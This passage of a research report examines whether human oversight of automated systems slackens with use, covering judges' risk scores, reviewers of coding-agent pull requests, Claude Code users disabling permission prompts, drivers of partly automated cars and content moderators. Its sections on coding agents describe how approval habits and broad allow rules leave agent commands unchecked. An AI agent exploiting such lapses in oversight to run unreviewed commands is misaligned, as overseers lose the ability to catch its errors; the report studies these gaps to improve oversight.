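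Some departures by judges made outcomes less fair, which an override rate alone would not reveal. Virginia judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants. In the courts where the score had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after courts adopted the tool. Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky widened the racial gap in lenient bail among people with identical scores.

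Even in the years when judges used the score most, it had no clear benefits. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending, and the overall rate of incarceration for nonviolent offences didn't change. The later decline in use shows that early use was a bad predictor of later use, but not that sentencing got worse.

### Judges who never used the score, and judges who use it selectively

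Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing score in July 2020. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges there for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. Their descriptions of it included "useless", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this version. The state's sentencing commission had found in its initial analysis that the tool had no impact on sentences.

Pruss attributes this to how courts work more than to distrust of algorithms. After years of public objections, the commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only a small box. The box suggested getting more information about low- and high-risk defendants, usually a background report from the probation department, and read "NA" for everyone else. Counties already had their own customs about when to order such reports, and many judges had heard little about the tool.

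Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and those who did probably knew more about risk scores than most judges. Their colleagues may have used the tool even less. Use might have been much higher in a pilot with volunteers and a hands-on project team.

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) found that other judges selectively invoked risk scores to justify stricter decisions. A judge who wants to detain someone can cite a high score as support, then leave a low score unmentioned in the next case. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. The judges faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, and a typical hearing lasted about five minutes.

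Court records are misleading when judges cite risk scores only in cases where the scores support their decisions. For example, suppose a judge detains 50 of 100 defendants without regard to the scores, in a court where half of all defendants score high. About 25 of the detained defendants will have high scores by chance. If the judge cites the score in those 25 cases, the transcripts will contain 25 mentions, all consistent with the decision, even though the score influenced none of them. The number of times officials refer to a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether they rely on it.

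Judges' own reports have a similar weakness. In one national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Yet the median Kentucky judge departed from the default for about two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The survey covered other places and tools, so the discrepancy doesn't mean anyone was dishonest, but an evaluator shouldn't substitute a survey for a record of decisions. Averages also hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's system, found that judges' use of it varied widely and their attitudes were divided. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent score, while 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

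### Child welfare and employment services

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores reports of possible child neglect to help decide which to investigate. A call screener takes the report, sees the score and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor may review. Pruss cites a study in which call screeners selected Black and white children for investigation at more similar rates than the tool alone would have. They did so by considering the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations.

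This is a more encouraging example of discretion than the racial pattern in Virginia. The result shows that screeners corrected some of the tool's effects, but not whether they corrected more or fewer as they got used to it. The county could find out by comparing screeners' decisions with the tool's recommendations year by year, separately for experienced and new staff. Someone would also have to review a sample of cases, since a revised tool might need less correction.

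The Polish employment service's profiling system ran for about five years, long enough for advisers' habits to change. To detect such a change, evaluators would need the same advisers' override rates from at least two periods and a record of any changes to the categories or the help assigned to each.

None of the studies in this section shows how the same officials' decisions changed over more than a year. The declines in Kentucky and Virginia are statewide, and Pruss and Esthappan interviewed judges about their practice but did not track their decisions. Longer studies of individual officials may exist elsewhere in the public sector, but it is unclear how many. States that already record who decided each case could measure how each official's decisions change without a new trial.

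## Records of people supervising coding agents and partly automated cars

GitHub, a website where developers store and share software, records who reviewed each proposed change and when, so researchers can compare a reviewer's early decisions with their later ones. The statewide court figures did not allow this comparison. Other records come from a coding agent's usage logs and from cameras in partly automated cars. In each case, a machine writes code, runs commands or steers, and a person has to notice when to stop it.

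### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

A coding agent submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that the people running the project can accept or refuse. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes, or comment without giving a verdict. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin between January and July 2025. They focused on 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

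The analysis split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and compared the approval rates. Because this compares reviewers with themselves, an influx of lenient newcomers can't explain a rise in the approval rate.

Approval rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late halves. About 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% less often, and 20% at the same rate. The rates are low because most reviews contained comments but no verdict, not because reviewers rejected most of the code.

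Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into tenths, from each person's earliest to latest:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews approving the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews asking for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The 14.5-point rise in approval from the first tenth to the last and the 6.7-point rise between halves are measures of the same trend. A straight-line rise of 14.5 points would put the second half's average about 8 points above the first half's, close to the 6.7-point rise.

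#### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have come to believe that the agents' code is good, which would be recalibration if they were right. They may be approving code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have habituated and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22% as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

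That argument is weak, because reviewers who had recalibrated would inspect less too. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, since someone who reads every line of a sound pull request may have no comments.

The rise in approvals could account for most of the fall in comments. If approvals never came with inline comments, the other 72.1% of reviews in the first tenth would have averaged 1.40 comments each. In the last tenth, these other reviews made up 57.6% of the total. At the same 1.40 comments each, the overall average would be 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals presumably include comments, so the real contribution is probably smaller. But we would expect comments to fall when approvals rise for any reason, including better code.

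The evidence on workload is also limited. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Later reviews were not clearly more likely to be approvals.

Some of these changes may reflect repeat visits to the same pull request. The paper counts reviews rather than pull requests, and reviewers often return to the same request. A first visit tends to produce comments, while a final visit, after the agent has fixed the problems, tends to produce an approval. Someone's earliest recorded review is likely to be a first visit and their latest a final one, so reviewers with only a dozen or so reviews could appear to become more approving, write fewer comments and respond later, even if they treated every pull request alike. The paper does not report how many reviews were return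 visits.

#### Whether the code got better

All four main agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways.

They estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, and found that experience mattered while the date contributed little. But a person's tenth review always comes after their ninth, so experience and date rise together, and the two effects are hard to separate when the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. They also found that the size of pull requests stayed about the same, but size is a weak indicator of how many mistakes each contained.

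In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved 37.8% of human pull requests and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, they approved 29.1% of human pull requests, about ten points below the rate for the agents'. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they should have approved more human code too.

This is good evidence against general leniency, but the same divergence would appear whether people had become used to the agents or the agents' code had improved. The mix of work may also have changed. If developers increasingly gave routine changes to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder and more likely to need revision.

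Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by about 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reviewers had therefore changed, rather than any one product. Approval could also have risen with experience because reviewers were getting better code. Several products may have improved during the same months, or reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks.

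The timing only partly fits habituation. Requests for changes followed the pattern expected from habituation, falling from 11.2% to 6.2% by the fifth tenth and changing little afterwards. But approvals stayed between 27% and 30% for the first four tenths and rose fastest at the end.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many defects turned up in approved code and whether that number changed as each reviewer gained experience. The paper has no such measure, as its authors acknowledge. If a project piloted an agent and then saw approvals rise this much, it would have good reason to audit a sample of the approved code, but it couldn't yet conclude that its reviewers had become careless.

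### A second look at the same comments

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) analysed the text of 10,104 inline comments by the same reviewers. Average approval per reviewer rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. This confirms the earlier calculation but isn't an independent replication, since the data are the same.

The researchers expected reviewers' comments to become vaguer and more repetitive. They measured variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, density of technical details such as file names and line numbers, and whether the comment asked a question, suggested an action or included code. None of the four measures declined consistently with experience. About 73% of comments in the first tenth and 71% in the last asked a question, suggested an action or included code, and average length stayed at about 17.5 words.

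Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as detailed as before. They could have been reviewing carefully and finding fewer problems, or they could have approved some pull requests with little review and reviewed the rest properly. The measures may also have missed subtler changes, because half the comments had 11 words or fewer.

A more sensitive method, which represents the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, did show that individuals' later comments differed from their earlier ones. The changes varied from person to person, and may have occurred only because people were reviewing different code. The paper describes a program trained on these differences as a usable "habituation classifier". But the program predicts only whether comments come from the later half of a person's record, so it would also count someone as "habituated" if their comments had become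 more perceptive.

The follow-up also reports no directional change in approval of human-written code, whereas the June paper reported a decline. The more cautious description is probably better, because the last month included only 207 reviews of human pull requests. Under either description, approval rose only for AI-written code.

### Users who stop approving each step

People who use a coding agent on their own computers can oversee it more closely than someone who reviews the finished code, but users of Anthropic's Claude Code can also turn off its permission prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how often they do this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

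The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work the agent does before handing back to the user. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each command can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in if something goes wrong. In the terms introduced at the start of this report, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

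Greater use of automatic approval could by itself explain why experienced users interrupt more often in Anthropic's data. Suppose that users always interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each command and 21% when they don't, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. New users, with 20% of sessions on automatic approval, would interrupt 5% of turns. Experienced users, with 40%, would interrupt 9%. Both figures match Anthropic's, although nobody in the example has become more or less watchful in either mode.

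The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was then the default, so part of the shift may reflect users changing the settings because they preferred to give the agent more independence. Someone who wanted automatic approval from the first day might take weeks to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

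This does not show that the new method works as well as the old one. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Users gave missing technical context or corrections as the reason for 32% of them, but in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. A user who returns after a long turn can still correct a badly written function, but may be too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

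#### What the approval rate leaves out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%, so the share of prompts that users refused had more than halved, from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic has not published the breakdown needed to tell whether users became less careful, the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or different people were receiving the prompts.

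The approval rate also omits every command that users have told the agent not to ask about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Suppose a user refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts, then writes a rule that covers 600 of the commands. If the user refuses 12 of the remaining 400, the approval rate is still 97%, but the user checks fewer than half as many commands.

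Users are much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes before starting work. They may be sensibly focusing their limited attention on the decision where their judgment matters most. But users often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they found an error, and a good plan can still lead to a dangerous command. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved such a command when one appeared.

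### How people decide what to check

Logs don't record why someone stopped checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked more when the task was important, and less when they were rushed, uninterested or confident in the AI. One said they examined the system's work at first, then decided it was good enough to leave alone.

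This is close to the checking rule from the theory section. Several participants knew they were checking less and thought it reasonable. Others realised only afterwards, sometimes because the AI had made an obvious mistake, such as citing an article that didn't exist. Surveys of how carefully users check would miss the lapses users hadn't noticed.

Some users described long exchanges with a coding agent in which they did little more than report that something still didn't work and ask for a fix. An evaluator who counted messages would have recorded a lot of human involvement.

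#### Better at finding hidden defects in the second round

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the automatic checks for another, and code with a hidden defect for the third. The hidden defects passed the automatic checks, so participants had to find them by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests.

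Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checks on about nine in ten tasks in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. A trial that stopped after the first round would have understated their ability to find and fix defects.

The improvement may not carry over to ordinary work. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice probably helped too, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the feedback. Few workplaces tell a reviewer within the hour which errors got through, or hide a defect in one task out of three.

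Participants' average confidence on the tasks with hidden defects hardly changed, going from 4.17 on a five-point scale in the first round to 4.09 in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect or failed to fix it. People who had used coding agents more often were no better or worse at finding the defects, which is weak evidence against a large loss of skill from using the agents.

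People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, and the second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that caution usually disappears after one success. The students in the life-support simulation stayed careful for much longer.

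### Four weeks with a partly automated Volvo

A partly automated car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. The operator in Uber's fatal crash had a similar job. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to lend partly automated cars to volunteers for about a month and film them driving. Unlike Uber's system, the systems in these cars were on sale to the public.

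The first study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), followed ten people driving a Volvo S90. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling a phone or the car's controls and screens, or had both hands off the wheel. Disengagement increased the longer people used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partly automated system. With adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance but doesn't steer, disengagement was about the same as in manual driving or lower.

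IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally included ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, who were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when using the system. After finding errors in how they had coded the Volvo video, the researchers recoded it and dropped the Range Rover data, which hadn't gone through the same validation. According to the correction notice, the Volvo drivers became more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, as they were at the beginning.

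A later analysis of the same drivers found a smaller second increase. They had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, a twelvefold rise. The odds of having both hands off with Pilot Assist were about 17 times those in manual driving, so this comparison may have been confused with the change over time in the correction notice.

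#### Three groups, two patterns

That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, bringing the total to 29 volunteers. Volvo dealers had updated the software in the study's cars during servicing, so each group drove a different version. The table shows the share of highway time drivers spent on activities that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

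| | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B closely fit the concern that early trials overstate how well oversight works later. For two weeks, these drivers were less distracted with the automation on than when driving themselves, and then their distraction more than tripled. A two-week trial would therefore have been reassuring. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start, so a trial with those drivers would have revealed the problem immediately and shown no later decline in attention.

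The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist on the highway for 1.0 hours in total and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction across ten people. In group A, the overall rise could be due to chance. Drivers also used the system less over time, and those who kept using it may have trusted it most, so part of the increase may come from cautious drivers dropping out of the average.

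Distraction also increased during manual driving in groups A and C, which trust in Pilot Assist can't directly explain. The drivers may have relaxed as the car became familiar, or the effect of being observed may have faded as they stopped thinking about the cameras. In the last two weeks, only group B was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. But group B's drivers almost never took their hands off the wheel, while group A's drivers took theirs off much more often than before, so a measure based on hands alone would have ranked the two groups the other way round.

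Only group C's cars had both software updates, the first of which let the automatic steering stay on through more stretches of road. The researchers had trained groups A and B with material that emphasised the system's limits, but they told group C about its potential benefits and demonstrated it first. They also recruited group C by different criteria, and its drivers used Pilot Assist far more, for about 26 hours in total. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained the differences in results. The training is an equally plausible cause, and an organisation might see a similar gap if it teaches its pilot reviewers about a tool's limits but teaches later recruits about its benefits.

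None of these measures shows how well drivers would have responded to a failure. Eating with steering assistance on may be safer than eating without it, and Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall.

### Tesla drivers who learned the warnings

Partly automated cars also monitor their drivers. The Tesla Model 3 studied in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) has a sensor that detects whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. If not, the display shows a silent reminder. If the driver doesn't respond, the car adds sounds, then slows down and disables the automatic steering for the rest of the trip. The researchers followed 14 people who had never used a partly automated car through a month and 12,161 miles of driving with Tesla's Autopilot.

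Between the first week and the fourth, silent reminders that did not escalate rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its warnings. In the seconds around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and drivers who let go after a reminder did so about a second sooner.

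A safety manager who tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that supervision was improving, while one who tracked first reminders would have concluded that it was getting worse. Neither count directly measures attention. Among the cases with only a silent reminder and clear enough video, about half showed the driver with a hand already on the wheel but not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The researchers also examined behaviour only around the warnings, not throughout each trip.

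The warnings improved drivers' behaviour in some respects. The system locked drivers out 16 times, including nine times in the first week and once in the fourth. Twelve of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver, so the decline mostly reflects one person learning to avoid the penalty. The result is still useful because that driver had been the most persistently inattentive of the 14 drivers.

The Volvo and Tesla studies used different measures and different volunteers, so they can't show which car keeps drivers more attentive. The rate of silent reminders in the Tesla was 25% higher in the third week than in the first, and it barely rose in the fourth. Drivers may have settled into a habit by then, but four weeks is too short to be sure. Mueller and colleagues say that MIT researchers are following Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods to find out.

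## Audits, disclosures and interviews in content moderation

Large social media platforms regularly re-check a sample of their human reviewers' decisions, which most of the organisations discussed so far did not do. Even so, brief searches of the research literature found no published study that measured accuracy over weeks for the same moderators or the same queue of posts. Platforms may have such data internally, but the public evidence is indirect and consists mainly of companies' own disclosures and interviews with moderators.

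### From the automated flag to the appeal

On TikTok, software usually checks each upload first. It removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful cases to human moderators, according to TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023). Moderators also review posts that users report, videos that become popular, and appeals from people whose posts TikTok has removed. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that Facebook also uses software to choose which posts moderators see first, based on their severity, popularity and likelihood of breaking the rules.

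Moderators see only some of the software's mistakes. They may never review a wrongly removed post unless its owner appeals, and they usually see a violation the software missed only if someone reports the post or it becomes popular.

Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. It trains the software on the reviewers' decisions, so if the reviewers' judgment drifts, the software may drift the same way. The two would then agree more often, which could look like an improvement.

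### How a moderator gets an accuracy score

In *The Trauma Floor*, an investigation for The Verge, Newton (2019) described how audits worked for Facebook moderators employed by the contractor Cognizant in Phoenix, Arizona. Each moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, and a second Cognizant employee, called a QA (for quality assurance), re-reviewed 50 or 60 of them, chosen at random. Facebook staff then audited some of the QA's decisions. A moderator who correctly removed a post but gave the wrong reason lost accuracy points.

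The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, below Facebook's target of 95%, and moderators who missed the target risked losing their jobs. At another Cognizant site, in Tampa, the target was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

A sample this small gives a noisy score. If a QA checks 55 decisions, three disagreements put the moderator below the 95% target. A moderator whose true agreement rate is 97% would miss the target in about 23% of weeks by chance. One moderator's weekly score is therefore nearly useless for detecting a gradual decline, although the average for a site of 1,000 people would be much more precise.

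### Why agreement can hide a shared drift

One moderator told Newton that the accuracy figure was "fake" because it measured only whether he and the auditor agreed. If both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules, and removes 90 of them and no other posts. An auditor who judges every post correctly disagrees about 10 posts, so the moderator's agreement score is 99%. A year later, both have come to accept 30 of the 100 violations. The moderator now removes 60 posts and the auditor would remove 70. The score is still 99%, but the share of violations caught has fallen from 90% to 60%.

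Several features of the Phoenix site could have produced such drift. During breaking news, moderators discussed difficult posts until they reached a consensus, which was sometimes wrong. Managers discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook, and one team leader invented a rule about images of choking. QAs worked at the same site, so they could pick up the same local rules.

Appeals by moderators could also inflate the score, because moderators had good reason to contest every decision that a QA marked wrong but no reason to contest one wrongly marked right. One former QA said moderators had confronted him in the car park over his marking five or six times in a year and threatened to beat him up.

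Facebook's audit of the quality assurance reviewers was a partial safeguard, since Facebook's own employees were less exposed to habits at the moderation site. But the rules they all applied changed almost daily, and an audit against the current rules can't show whether reviewers would still judge last year's posts the same way.

### TikTok's falling error rate and shrinking staff

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires large platforms to publish regular figures on moderation. TikTok's cover almost three years:

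| Period | Moderators for the EU | Error rate of automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | 6% |
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 1.4% |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | – |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 0.9% |
| January–June 2025 | about 4,530 | 0.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 2.4% |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | – |

The first drop, from 6% to 1.4%, coincided with a change in what the figure covered. The 6% covered videos and advertisements that TikTok had removed automatically and then reinstated after an appeal. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* also included automated restrictions, which limit who can see a post without removing it.

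This change alone could account for the drop. TikTok automatically removed about 6.4 million items in those three months. At September's reversal rate of 6%, it would have reversed about 383,000 of those removals. Adding 21 million automated restrictions with no reversals would lower the rate to 1.4%. TikTok restricted about 61 million items in the period, so only about a third of those restrictions would need to have been automated.

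The later rise in errors is also hard to interpret, because the figures don't cover the same material. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) put accuracy at 99.2% for the first half of that year, and Social Media Today (2026) reported 97.6% for the second half, but TikTok had begun to include comments by then, according to Global Dating Insights.

These rates all cover automated decisions, not the performance of human moderators, yet they depend on people who are supposed to catch the software's errors. Suppose the software wrongly removes 100 of 5,000 posts, the owners of 60 appeal, and human reviewers restore 54. The reported error rate is then 1.1%. If the reviewers grow complacent and restore only 24, the reported rate falls to 0.5%, so worse oversight makes the software appear more accurate.

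#### Whether fewer moderators meant more work for each

TikTok's moderation staff fell 41% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, based on figures in Social Media Today (2026). The DSA didn't prevent this decline. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament on behalf of the European Commission that the DSA has no specific rules on how many resources a platform must devote to moderation.

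The cut doesn't necessarily mean that each moderator had more to do, because software took over much of the work. Over three months in late 2023, TikTok removed about 6.5 million items without automation, or roughly 345 a month for each moderator. In the first half of 2026, only 5.9% of about 104 million removals involved human review, or roughly 270 a month for each moderator. This comparison is rough because removals are only part of the job and the newer total probably includes comments. The cases left for moderators are probably harder, since TikTok's software handles the clearest violations, so moderators could make more mistakes even if they were as careful as before.

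### Meta's two indicators disagree

Meta's figures improved on one measure and worsened on another. Its "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram that it later reversed, was 7.47% from April to September 2024, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2024). The rate fell to 4.1% in the first half of 2025. But the share of complaints that led Meta to restore a Facebook post rose from 25% to 35%.

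The overturn rate also varied widely by language. For ordinary Facebook posts in 2025, Meta reported rates for 24 languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. All were above the overall rate of 4.1%, so the overall figure must include a lot of other material that Meta rarely restored.

The complaint figures are more useful for studying human oversight because the balance between people and software changed sharply in some categories. The table compares the figures for ordinary Facebook posts in the EU between the two periods.

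| | Removed without automation, 2024 | Removed without automation, 2025 | Restored per 100 complaints, 2024 | Restored per 100 complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 5% | 19% | 25 | 35 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 5% | 6% | 26 | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 44% | 85% | 18 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 25% | 89% | 15 | 16 |

Restorations rose steeply for nudity, which software still handled almost entirely. They barely changed for bullying and violence, even though people presumably made most of those removals in 2025. Non-automated removals for violence and incitement more than quadrupled, from about 140,000 to 607,000. Reviewers therefore seem to have taken on much more of this work without a rise in successful complaints.

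This is mild evidence against a decline, but it has large gaps. Meta changed some of its categories between the two reports, and some restorations resulted from complaints made in earlier periods. Complaints about removals can't reveal violations that moderators left up. And Meta decides the complaints itself, so its appeal reviewers could make the same mistakes as the moderators.

Even Meta's estimates of how much harmful content remains on its platforms depend on its reviewers. Particle News, a news summary site, says Meta attributed increases in several estimates to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says AI will now help produce the estimates, so future figures may not be comparable with past ones either.

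#### A judge from outside the company

Independent bodies can now review platforms' decisions, so the company isn't grading itself. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe (2026), disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that similar bodies disagreed with TikTok in 17 of the 30 cases they formally decided in the second half of 2024. TikTok reported 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the same period.

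Both figures could be right, because people are much more likely to pursue a dispute when they think the platform made a mistake. The 59% is therefore a poor estimate of how often platforms are wrong. It is also a poor measure of change over time, because Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and the newer cases may be quite different. An outside body that re-reviewed a random sample each year would give much better evidence.

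### Hiring surges

Facebook had about 4,500 moderators in May 2017, when it announced that it would hire more, and about 15,000 by the end of 2018. The expansion followed heavy criticism of violent and exploitative posts on the site. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) says the company more than doubled its review teams in each of the two years, mostly through contractors. Cognizant, which had hired thousands of moderators for Facebook and other platforms, later left the content moderation business, according to The Verge's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations*.

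Facebook didn't publish comparable accuracy figures from before, during and after the expansion, so this isn't a good test of what extra staff achieve. The Phoenix scores come from one site in the middle of the expansion. Facebook's total staff may not have fallen when a contractor left, since other companies could have taken over the work.

Temporary surges in reviewers would resemble a pilot more closely. Meta says it can quickly move reviewers to a country during a crisis, but its report gives no accuracy figures for such periods, and it is unclear whether any platform has published them. A surge might not raise accuracy, because the added reviewers are new to the local language or rules and the crisis makes posts harder to judge.

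### What moderators describe

Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees in Phoenix, where about 1,000 people moderated posts. They said they spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day, and that managers asked for an explanation if the number fell into the 200s. A more recent paper, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cites 10 to 30 seconds per decision, and sometimes thousands of decisions in a shift.

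Several people told Newton about panic attacks and other symptoms of trauma, and one said he had used marijuana at work almost every day. Staff whom Facebook made available said, with their boss sitting beside them, that they felt safe and supported, and one said most posts were mild. Neither group is a representative sample.

Later research has also focused on moderators' health. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines about their work and mental health. Participants needed at least three months in the job, so the survey left out anyone who had quit sooner.

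Moderators often become less sensitive to disturbing posts, which research cited in *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes as a natural way of adapting to the work. This could help or hurt accuracy. A moderator who no longer feels sick at a violent video may be able to watch it to the end and apply the rule correctly, but might also start to regard borderline violence as normal.

A few accounts describe changes in staff members' judgment. Six moderators told Newton that conspiracy theories were often well received among staff. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, some moderators began to believe the false claims they were supposed to assess. One quality assurance auditor promoted the idea that the Earth is flat, and another came to believe conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. If auditors come to share moderators' false beliefs, scores that measure agreement between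 the two groups won't reveal the problem.

Experiments support this concern by showing that repeated exposure to a claim tends to make it seem more accurate. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* tested this with working moderators and, as its title indicates, found that prompting them to think about accuracy protected them from this effect.

#### Separating complacency from other causes

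Moderators talked to Newton mainly about distress, time pressure and confusing rules, rather than complacency towards automated flags. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites more direct evidence from research that found moderators tend to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions. That finding supports the claim that the problem exists, but not that it grows over time.

The causes should affect different decisions, which would help an evaluator with detailed records tell them apart:

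| Cause | Where decisions should change |
|---|---|
| Complacency towards the flag | Moderators accept more wrong flags, with less change on posts that arrive without one |
| Distress | Mainly on graphic or upsetting posts |
| Fatigue | Across most categories, worst late in a shift and better after rest |
| Shared false beliefs | On posts about particular claims, with local auditors making the same mistakes |
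| Policy change | For all moderators from about the same date, only on posts that the new rule covers |

Policy change is the easiest cause to mistake for a change in the moderator. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to consider a recent break-up when judging posts that expressed hatred of a gender. "I hate all men" still broke the rules unless the person posting it had just left a boyfriend. A moderator who removed a break-up post like this in December and allowed an identical one in February would have been right both times. Several causes can also operate at once. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because Facebook's internal news feed showed them an outdated instruction. A tired moderator with 30 seconds per post is less likely to look for a newer one.

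## How to measure oversight as it is in routine use

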